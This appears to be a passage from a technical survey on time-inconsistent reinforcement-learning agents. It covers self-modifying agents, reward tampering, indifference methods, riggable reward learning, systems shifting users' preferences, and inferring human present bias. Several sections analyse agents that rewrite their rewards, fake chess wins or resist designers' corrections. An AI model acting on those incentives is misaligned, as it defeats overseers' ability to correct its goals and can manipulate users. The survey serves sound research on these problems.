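In the only equilibrium, the estimate is about −4.00 and the agent has about a 48 per cent chance of escaping at each step. Policy iteration doesn't find it because each round multiplies a small error by more than 10 and reverses its sign.

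Smaller updates would prevent the cycle in this example. If the agent moves its estimate only a twentieth of the way to the new value each round, the estimates go from 0 to −4.09, then to −4.04, and then stay within 0.01 of −4.00. Eshwar and colleagues' slow value updates have a similar effect, although one example doesn't show that their algorithm always converges.

### Continuous time with a deadline

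A fixed end date can restore convergence. In *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) study agents that act continuously until a fixed date and receive an entropy bonus. They prove that policy iteration converges exponentially to an equilibrium policy from any sufficiently smooth starting estimate.

The usual convergence proof relies on each round improving the policy, which doesn't generally happen for time-inconsistent agents. Huang and colleagues also can't measure the distance to the equilibrium, because they can't assume that one exists. They instead show that successive estimates get closer together exponentially fast and therefore approach a limit, and that this limit gives an equilibrium policy. They say the only earlier convergence result was for an investor who cares about mean and variance, and that it required a starting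 policy close to the equilibrium.

Their theorem applies only if the agent's actions affect the average direction in which the state moves but not the size of the random shocks. This excludes Lesmana and Pun's investor, because holding more stock also makes the investor's wealth more volatile.

### The size of problem these methods have handled

The experiments are small. Eshwar and colleagues use a shop with three states and at most three actions. Cao and Wang's largest example has six states, although its actions vary continuously, and the algorithm is given all the transition probabilities. Lesmana and Pun's investor makes 100 decisions, but the state is a single number and the agent is given most of the structure in advance. The agents tested on Atari games faced larger problems, but they followed the first self's plan or used fixed hyperbolic weights, and did not look for an equilibrium.

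Storage is one obstacle to using these algorithms on larger problems. For a task with 100 steps, an ordinary learner stores 100 values for each state and action, one per step. Lesmana and Pun's general method stores 171,700, one for each combination of current step, evaluating self and reward date. It needs even more if preferences also depend on the evaluating self's state. If the selves differ only in their discount weights, the agent can store unweighted expected rewards and apply the weights later, which reduces the number to 5,050. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting avoids this storage problem, but Eshwar and colleagues' algorithm for it samples every state-action pair in every round, which is impractical when the state is a video-game screen.

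## Agents that expect their reward function to change

When an agent's reward function changes, its selves at different times disagree about what should count as a reward, as with the factory whose reward switches from paper clips to staples. This differs from a shift in discount weights, which makes them disagree about how much a reward on a given date should count.

A reward function is usually a computer program, so an agent may be able to block a change to it, cause one or write a new function itself. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which reward function it uses to judge the future and which later actions it expects.

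### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents with complete control over their own goals. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the reward function it will have at the next step, which may be its current one. The reward function at time t, u_t, gives every history a number between 0 and 1.

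Let h be the history once the current step is over, π the agent's present policy and π_{t+1} the policy it will follow after the change. The paper compares three ways to value an action:

- A hedonistic agent uses the expected value of u_{t+1}(h) + γ · V^π(h), and judges every later step by the reward function it will have adopted by then.
- An ignorant agent uses the expected value of u_t(h) + γ · V_t^π(h). It judges all later steps by its present reward function and assumes that it will keep its present policy.
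- A realistic agent uses the expected value of u_t(h) + γ · V_t^{π_{t+1}}(h). It also judges by its present reward function, but it predicts what it will do after the change.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can get a reward of 0.8 per step by making paper clips. It could also install a reward function that always gives 1. It would then stop making clips because it would have no reason to continue.

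| Agent | Value of keeping its reward function | Value of installing the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 |

The paper proves a theorem for each row. Installing the constant function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, because it yields the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then in every situation it actually reaches, its later policies also choose actions that are optimal by its first reward function. It may still make harmless changes to itself, such as replacing its code with a faster version.

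The ignorant agent is naive and the realistic agent is sophisticated. The hedonistic agent has no counterpart among the discounting agents, because no discounting agent evaluates future outcomes by its future preferences.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own reward to 1. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because its later self would then play worse chess. The theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

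In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. By these theorems, his argument applies only to the realistic agent. That agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its first reward function. If it is supposed to learn its goal by updating that function, it will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

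In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the user update the reward function too. They distinguish the intended reward function, which encourages the task the user wants, from the implemented one, which computes the agent's rewards and may be wrong. Let Θ_t be the implemented function at time t, and R(S;Θ) the reward that Θ gives for state S. At time k, a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the expected value of

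R(S_{k+1};Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2};Θ_{k+2}) + …

up to the end of the task. A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1};Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2};Θ_k) + …

The paper traces this second objective to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

The standard agent is time-consistent because all its selves want to maximize the total reward received, whichever function produces it. This also gives the agent a reason to tamper with its reward function. A current-reward-function agent judges future outcomes by the function it has now, so it gains nothing by making its later rewards easier to earn. However, it is time-inconsistent, because each self judges by a different function.

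The paper describes two ways to plan under this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts that its later selves will act on their own reward functions, and works out its best action by backward induction. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it controlled all its later actions and would always judge them by Θ_k. This agent needs less computation because it does not have to predict any reward function.

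### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are Θ_diamond = 1 and Θ_rock = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with these values reversed. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both. Two other squares each switch one parameter between −1 and 1. The user's square is on the agent's shortest route to the rocks, and walking around it takes two extra steps.

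The table simplifies the problem to one rock and one diamond and gives the reward per step once the objects are in place. Each agent's column shows how that agent values the route when it sets out.

| Route | What ends up in the goal area | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Around the user | rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
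| Around the user, then over the diamond parameter | both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The standard agent sets both parameters to 1 and collects both kinds of object. The TI-considering agent foresees that, after a correction, its later selves would collect the diamond, which its current reward function values at −1. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks. It also avoids the parameter squares, because changing the parameters would lead its later selves to do something other than gather only rocks.

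The TI-ignoring agent gives all three routes the same value, because it expects to push only the rock whichever one it takes. It takes the shortest route, steps on the user's square and receives the correction. From then on it gathers diamonds, as the user intended.

However, the agent never aims to be corrected. It would have no reason to go to a far corner if the user stood there, and it would step on a parameter square that lay on its shortest route.

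### What the results assume

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so increases its reward. They look for such goals by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence its later reward function only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that function, to a reward it cares about.

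The TI-considering agent takes into account that its action can affect its next reward function, which affects its next action and so a later state. It judges that state by its present reward function. The TI-ignoring agent leaves this effect out of its planning because it assumes that a new reward function would not affect its next action.

The results depend on up to three assumptions about the implemented reward function:

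- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, even a TI-ignoring agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it holds no clues about how the world will develop. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent may change it because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
- It is state-based, meaning that it rewards states of the world and not the reward functions the agent will have later. If the present function paid a bonus for every update, even a TI-ignoring agent would seek out updates.

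Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it, and a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. The result for TI-ignoring agents holds without the second assumption if the agent also assumes that its later selves will not look at the reward function for clues. The paper claims only that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper.

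### Whether SARSA and Q-learning fit the two types

The paper suggests that "some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering", and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. It reports no experiment on this. The suggestion is based on studies, including the one by Langlois and Everitt, in which actions are overridden but the reward function stays the same.

Suppose an agent plays the simplified grid many times, and the state it observes includes the two parameters. Ordinary SARSA and ordinary Q-learning are not current-reward-function agents of either type, because both learn from whatever reward arrives. After a correction, the diamond brings a reward of 1, so they learn that the route past the user is worth 1. They also learn that the route over the diamond parameter is worth 2, so they learn to tamper.

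The two algorithms differ only if the designer recalculates all the rewards with one fixed function. In this version, the agent keeps a table of values for the initial reward function, so it counts a rock as 1 and a diamond as −1 regardless of the reward it received at the time.

| Learner | Rewards in the target | Later action in the target | Value of the route past the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | as they arrive | push the diamond | 1 |
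| Q-learning | as they arrive | push the diamond | 1 |
| SARSA | by the initial function | push the diamond | −1 |
| Q-learning | by the initial function | push the rock | 1 |

With recalculated rewards, SARSA rejects the correction, like a TI-considering agent, and Q-learning is indifferent to it, like a TI-ignoring agent. The suggestion is therefore right about the later action but omits the recalculation of rewards. It also holds only for SARSA variants that use the action the later self actually took. A variant that draws the next action from the policy for the initial reward function would use pushing the rock as the next action in its update target, which would make it TI-ignoring.

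### When naivety serves the user

The TI-ignoring agent does badly by its first self's preferences, as naive discounting agents often do. It ends up with a diamond in the goal area, which scores −1 on its first reward function, while the TI-considering agent scores 1 on the same function. The TI-ignoring agent is still judged better because the standard is now the user's intention, which only its later self serves.

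If the first reward function is correct and the change is an accident, the ranking reverses. Suppose the agent starts with the intended parameters, but its shortest route crosses the square that switches Θ_diamond to −1. The TI-ignoring agent steps on the square. Both kinds of object then have negative value, so it leaves the goal area empty. The TI-considering agent walks around the square and delivers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

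A TI-ignoring agent also fails to prepare for a new goal. Suppose the paper-clip factory can order wire today that will make 100 clips but no staples, or wire that will make either 90 clips or 90 staples. Production starts tomorrow, after the designers have switched the reward to staples. The TI-ignoring agent compares 100 clips with 90, orders the clip wire and makes no staples. The TI-considering agent predicts that it will make no clips with either wire after the switch, so it prefers to prevent the switch.

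### Compensating the agent for the change

Designers can get similar behaviour from an agent that knows about the change by paying it for what it will lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that should maximise one reward function, R, until a certain time and then switch to another, R′. At the switch, it receives a one-off reward of

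C = V*(R) − V(R′)

where V*(R) is the most it could still have expected under the old function and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. The compensation and the new rewards together have an expected value of V*(R), exactly as if no switch had taken place. Before the switch, the agent therefore has no reason to work for R′ or to resist the change. Afterwards, the compensation is already settled, so the agent maximises R′.

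With compensation, the agent still orders the clip wire, preparing only for clips even though it correctly predicts the switch to staples. The clip wire gives a compensation of 100 − 0 = 100 and no staples, for a total of 100. The other wire gives a compensation of 90 − 90 = 0 and 90 staples, for a total of 90.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the customers are adults, and the robot judges age correctly from appearance two-thirds of the time. It loses 1 if it asks for identification, so it avoids asking. Staff check 1 per cent of customers and correct any mistakes they find, and the robot loses 1 for each of these mistakes. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving someone who has a wristband. The table gives its expected rewards per customer.

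| Who gets a wristband | Reward at the door | Reward at the bar | Total | Total with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who look adult | −0.003 | 0.500 | 0.497 | −0.003 |
| Everyone | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.990 | −0.005 |

If the robot switches from the door reward to the bar reward after its first action and receives no compensation, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. With compensation, extra sales no longer affect its total reward, so it goes back to judging people by appearance.

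Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this arrangement is unstable because the agent could delete the compensation without expecting to lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new rewards, which should give the agent a small reason to keep the compensation.

### Learning processes the agent cannot influence

An agent can accept an update and prepare for it if it treats updates as evidence about what the user wants. If the factory's agent thinks there is an even chance that the user wants staples, the clip wire is worth 50 to it and the flexible wire 90, so it orders the flexible wire. But an agent that learns its own goal may try to influence what it learns.

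*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child would get a reward of 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function.

| What the child believes | What the choice of parent does | Learning process |
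|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | reveals their shared answer | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | decides whose answer counts, without changing the odds | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | decides the career | riggable |

In the third case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1 without learning anything. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change.

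Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still give an agent an incentive to manipulate its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if its opponent wins instead. Either way, the toss is equally likely to make the reward depend on white winning or on black winning. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

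Direct learning is one of two kinds of uninfluenceable learning that Everitt and colleagues describe. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it is uncertain about and infers from the user's data. In the grid, if it trusts the correction, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. A programmer could easily build a TI-ignoring agent by mistake, by having it plan with its current best guess of that function. A direct learner has to include in each imagined future what it would have learned by then.

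The other kind uses a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have implemented if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, if the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have corrected the parameters. It then gathers diamonds whichever route it takes.

Both agents may still have an incentive to seek more information about the reward function, and could do so in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user. The direct learning agent relies on assumptions about how the user's data relates to the user's wishes. It can't check these assumptions because it never observes the intended rewards, and if the assumptions are wrong, it may treat a valid correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

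The paper therefore proposes an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. Such an agent would prepare for updates without trying to stop the user from replacing a faulty learning process.

### When the user's own preferences change

The grid has a correct answer because the user always wants diamonds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that preferences stay fixed. It extends the Markov decision process so that each step includes the person's state of mind, written θ, as well as the state of the world. θ determines how the person evaluates what happens, and the system's actions can affect both states.

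In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his original state of mind, Bob assigns each exposure a reward of −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns each further exposure a reward of 100. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under both sets of preferences.

A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as they occur will expose him to conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. It has the same objective as the standard agent, but it alters a person instead of a program. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven alternatives.

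| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that step | encourages the system to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts | those the person would have had without the system | cannot help the person improve on them |
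| Constrained real-time | the person's at that step, but the system may not affect how they develop | often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | the person's at that step, with no planning ahead | still favours influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | one set that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | all those the person could come to have | often permits only inaction |

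Carroll and colleagues link the initial-reward objective to the current-reward-function agents in the 2021 paper. The two match closely only while the reward function stays the same. When it changes, the initial-reward objective keeps the first preferences, as a precommitted agent does, whereas a current-reward-function agent adopts the new function. They add that regular updates may not free a person from locked-in preferences. If a user, Bob, is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him one, and he will still want the same content at the next update.

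A system that judges by a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet. Becoming one changes his preferences, so that he values each step at −10, but the system still encourages him to remain a poet.

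Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a policy only if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then rules out any of these policies that is worse than another of them under some of those preferences and better under none. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction. It would also leave the agent in the grid idle, because the parameter squares can make both kinds of object count as −1.

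Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also show that the same mathematics can describe a situation in which the influence seems welcome, so the formal structure alone may not determine whose preferences should count.

More recent work tries to distinguish kinds of preference change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers whether an AI system should follow a person's latest moral preferences, earlier ones or a combination. It argues that the system should take account of legitimate changes, such as those that lead to well-formed preferences, and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists causes of change, including age, hunger, acting on a preference and the passage of time alone.

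Time alone changes the hyperbolic discounter's preferences, so a system that serves it has to choose between its day-1 and day-31 preferences.

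## Telling naive from sophisticated agents by their behaviour

Before a system can choose between a person's conflicting preferences, it has to detect that they conflict. It should also determine whether the person foresees the conflict, because a naive person may need help that a sophisticated one does not. Naive and sophisticated agents often do the same thing, so a person's behaviour may not show which kind they are.

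### Why one set of choices may not be enough

In Laibson's exercise example, naive and sophisticated agents both skip exercise today, and with logarithmic utility both spend their wealth at the same rate. Even when the two types act differently, an observer who doesn't know what the agent likes can explain its behaviour by its tastes instead. The sophisticated agent in the film example wrote its report on the second Saturday, but a time-consistent person who cared least about that day's film would have done the same.

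*Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman, 2021) proposes comparing two versions of the same problem, one with an extra opportunity to do the task. Even if the person doesn't use this opportunity, it can make only a naive person finish later and only a sophisticated person finish earlier.

The four Saturdays from O'Donoghue and Rabin show both effects. The table gives the Saturday on which each agent acts, with β = 0.5.

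| Task | Available Saturdays | Naive agent acts on | Sophisticated agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Write the report | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Use the ticket | 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Use the ticket | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |

When the third Saturday is available, the naive agent no longer writes the report on the second, because it expects to write it a week later. The sophisticated agent knows that it wouldn't write on the third Saturday, so adding that date doesn't change its behaviour. In the ticket example, the sophisticated agent is willing to wait two weeks for the film worth 8. If there is also a film on the second Saturday, it predicts that it would settle for that one, so it sees the film on the first Saturday instead. The naive agent plans to see the last film in either case.

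In the versions with three Saturdays, both types act on the same day. The observer therefore has to see both versions, and the person's preferences must not change between them.

### Predictions of one's own choices

Researchers can also ask people what they expect to do. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. Over seven weeks, they made these choices for the same day and for later dates, and predicted how many tasks they would choose when the work was immediate. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for any later date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Estimates for individual participants imply that they understood only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias. If this is a share of the gap between β and 1, they predicted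 their choices as if β were 0.97 or 0.98.

The table shows how the three answers distinguish the types for an agent who would choose 100 tasks for a later date. The biased agents do 11 per cent less work when the day comes.

| Agent | Chosen in advance | Predicted choice on the day | Actual choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fully naive | 100 | 100 | 89 |
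| Sophisticated | 100 | 89 | 89 |
| Average participant | 100 | 98 or 99 | 89 |

The participants were therefore partially naive, and much closer to fully naive than to sophisticated.

Participants in the experiment also showed projection bias. They wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks if they decided just after finishing some tasks than if they decided beforehand. This effect can be as large as the present bias, so a researcher who asked rested people about future work and tired people about immediate work would overestimate their present bias.

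Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. If an accurate prediction earns a bonus, the later self has a reason to match it. A sophisticated person could use the bonus as a commitment device by predicting more work than they would otherwise do. But without a bonus, people have less reason to predict carefully.

### Demand for commitment

An agent has a reason to pay for a commitment device only if it expects to change its mind. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) tested whether present bias predicts demand for such a device. It studied choices about work because several experiments with money had failed to find the usual patterns of time inconsistency. People who showed more present bias in these choices were more likely to want a binding commitment.

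The result suggests that some participants foresaw at least part of their bias. They may have foreseen only a little of it, since even slight awareness can make a commitment device attractive if it has little downside.

However, people may accept a commitment for other reasons. If it is free, someone who never expects to want the option it rules out loses nothing by accepting, and may do so to please the experimenter. Willingness to pay is better evidence of sophistication, though a person may also pay because they misunderstand the offer.

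More self-knowledge can even reduce demand for commitment. In the exercise example, suppose the agent can pay a small fee today for a contract that fines it 1.5 if it doesn't exercise tomorrow. Tomorrow's self will value exercising at −6 + ½ · 8 = −2, so the fine is too small to make it exercise.

| Believed factor β̂ | What the agent expects to do tomorrow if it signs | Signs today |
|---|---|---|
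| 1 (fully naive) | exercise, as it would without the contract | no |
| 0.6 (partially naive) | exercise to avoid the fine | yes |
| 0.5 (sophisticated) | skip and pay the fine | no |

The partially naive agent expects to value exercising at −1.2, which is better than a fine of 1.5, so it signs. It then skips exercising and pays the fine. An observer who took signing as evidence of sophistication would mistake this agent for a sophisticated one.

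Sophisticated agents may also refuse a commitment that would work. Suppose the contract instead forces the agent to exercise, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent will be ill, and exercising while ill has a total value of −10 rather than 2. Today's self values the contract at ½(0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 10) = −0.2 and turns it down.

### Detours around temptation

A sophisticated agent without a commitment device can sometimes avoid a temptation by taking a different route. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used such detours to infer what an agent wants and whether it foresees its own choices. Their agents walk across a grid to find a place to eat, such as a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2.

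Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe. This route passes D2, where she gives in and stops. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids D2.

For example, suppose both discount hyperbolically with k = 1, and value donuts at 10 and the cafe at 18.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step before D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
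| D1 | 7 | 1.25 | – |
| D2 | 8 | 1.11 | 5.00 |
| Cafe, past D2 | 10 | 1.64 | 4.50 |
| Cafe, by the longer route | 12 | 1.38 | – |

At the start, Alice most wants to take the short route to the cafe, but one step before D2 she prefers the donuts. Beth predicts that the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 1.11 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route. Without the longer route, she would go to D1.

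Someone who preferred donuts would have gone to D1, which is closer, and someone who consistently preferred the cafe would have walked past D2. In this example, a naive agent takes Alice's route only if the cafe is worth between 13.75 and 20, and a sophisticated agent takes Beth's route only if it is worth between 16.25 and 20. If the cafe were worth more than 20, Beth could resist the donuts and would take the short route.

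Evans and colleagues' naive and sophisticated agents differ in one term of the model. To predict a choice d steps ahead, the naive agent keeps counting delays from today, while the sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, as its later self will. All the agents sometimes make mistakes, because they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(α · value). A larger α means fewer mistakes.

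The observer considers many possible agents, which differ in type, utilities, beliefs, and values of k and α. By Bayes' rule, each agent's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would take the observed steps. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over limited ranges.

With α = 1 and the values in the table, the naive agent turns into D2 about 62 per cent of the time, because the donuts are worth only 0.5 more than the cafe. An agent that counted the utilities of 18 and 10 in full would turn in there about 0.03 per cent of the time. Alice's route is therefore strong evidence that she is naive, unless her choices are very noisy. Inference with the model led to the same conclusion under the assumption that she knew all about the restaurants.

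False beliefs can also explain an agent's behaviour. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have gone there believing it was open and then settled for the cafe.

### Comparison with human judgements

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same routes. The first experiment had 120 participants, who knew that the walker was well informed and who had seen earlier trips suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations of one of the routes. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's route and to avoiding temptation for Beth's.

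In the second experiment, people had no information about the walker's preferences or knowledge. The noodle shop was closed on Beth's trip, and the two donut stores could differ in quality on Alice's. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the participants, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. Time inconsistency ranked lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the example above. A single detour is therefore weak evidence of an agent's type if the observer knows little else about the agent.

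In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts on two trips and the cafe on one. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

This result is less persuasive than the first two. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points for the participants' answers, and an even split falls within it. For a yes-or-no question put to 50 people, the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points. The answers suggest that people don't simply count choices, but they don't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe. Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove that the model is right, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards.

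### How much of the reward function an observer can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much an observer could learn from unlimited data. They define naive, sophisticated and precommitted (which they call "resolute") policies for any discount function. They prove that all three exist in any environment that must end within a fixed number of steps, and that the naive and sophisticated policies can depend on the current state alone.

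In one example, a person can buy a gym membership for 1, exercise one step later for a reward of −16, and get a benefit of 30 one step after that. At each point the person can go home instead, which is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it.

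These differences identify the type only if the observer already knows the rewards. The table compares two possible reward functions for the naive person.

| Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Later benefit | Naive value of buying | Naive value of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The naive person behaves identically in both cases, even if they make mistakes with probabilities that depend on the values, as Skalse and Abate assume. But without discounting, the best plan is to buy the membership and then exercise under the first reward function or go home under the second. A system designed to correct the person's present bias couldn't determine from this behaviour whether to encourage exercise.

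The observer can't identify the person's type either. Under the second reward function, naive, sophisticated and non-discounting agents all value buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so any of them would buy the membership and go home as often as the naive agent with the first reward function does.

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for this ambiguity. Two reward functions produce the same naive behaviour if and only if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the naive value of every action by the same amount. The corresponding condition holds for sophisticated agents, but Skalse and Abate do not have an exact condition for resolute agents.

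They also prove that the ambiguity affects almost every environment that must end. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. The only possible exception is when γ equals the weight the observed agent gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 for k = 1.

Even that match may not be enough. With γ = 0.5, the best plan in the gym example is to go home immediately under the first reward function and to buy the membership under the second. Skalse and Abate show that such problems exist unless the two discount functions agree at every delay that can occur.

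Their theorems allow any reward function and concern behaviour in one environment at a time. An observer can learn more by watching the agent in other environments. For example, if the benefit of exercise came immediately, the person would exercise under the first reward function, where exercising would be worth 14, but not under the second, where it would be worth −1. An observer can also rule out some reward functions in advance. In Evans and colleagues' model, for instance, different trips to the same restaurant have the same utility.

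### When a system needs a hyperbolic model of the person

A system may be able to help someone without accurately modelling how they discount. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) considers an app that encourages people to do their physical therapy. The person can reach a goal or stop at a nearer distraction with a smaller reward. At each step, the app can intervene to make the person temporarily more farsighted. Moore and colleagues regard a missed intervention as worse than an unnecessary one.

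They show that the app can treat a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one with

γ = 1/(1 + k)

and never miss a necessary intervention. This γ is the weight on a reward one step away, where the hyperbolic function is steepest. Applying it at every step makes the modelled person at least as impatient as the real one. The proof assumes that actions have certain outcomes, that there are no rewards or costs along the way, and that the app treats its interventions as fully effective.

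Another common choice is γ = e^(−k), which comes from the average hazard rate in Sozou's model. It also avoids missed interventions but causes more unnecessary ones. Suppose k = 1, a distraction is available now, and a goal worth 1 is two steps further away.

| Model of the person | Value of the goal | The app intervenes if the distraction is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0.333 | at least 0.333 |
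| Exponential, γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.5 | 0.25 | at least 0.25 |
| Exponential, γ = e^(−k) = 0.368 | 0.135 | at least 0.135 |

If the distraction is worth 0.3, the person will reach the goal unaided, but both exponential models lead the app to intervene. If it is worth 0.2, only the model with γ = e^(−k) leads the app to intervene.

Moore and colleagues then simulated hyperbolic discounters in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. When the app was given what each action would lead to, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as with complete knowledge of the person. When it had to learn this from experience, it did better with the exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k) than with the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately overall, but its errors caused more missed interventions. It also took far more computation.

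The exponential model's advantages have limits. The app still needs to know k, which it might estimate from a questionnaire. For people who were already farsighted, γ = e^(−k) worked better. Learning γ from the person's behaviour also became more competitive as the goal moved further away.

The simulated people in Moore and colleagues' study do not make new plans as they go, so the study doesn't cover preference reversals. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether a system with an exponential model could plan interventions that encourage people to precommit.

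In the restaurant example, whether a person needs help depends on how they respond to a preference reversal. A hyperbolic model that compares the destinations only at the start predicts that Alice and Beth will both reach the cafe, so it misses Alice's stop at D2. The exponential model with γ = 0.5 assigns a value of 0.078 to D1 and no more than 0.018 to the cafe, so it predicts that both will go to D1. A system that relied on the exponential model would intervene for both, although Beth would reach the cafe without help.
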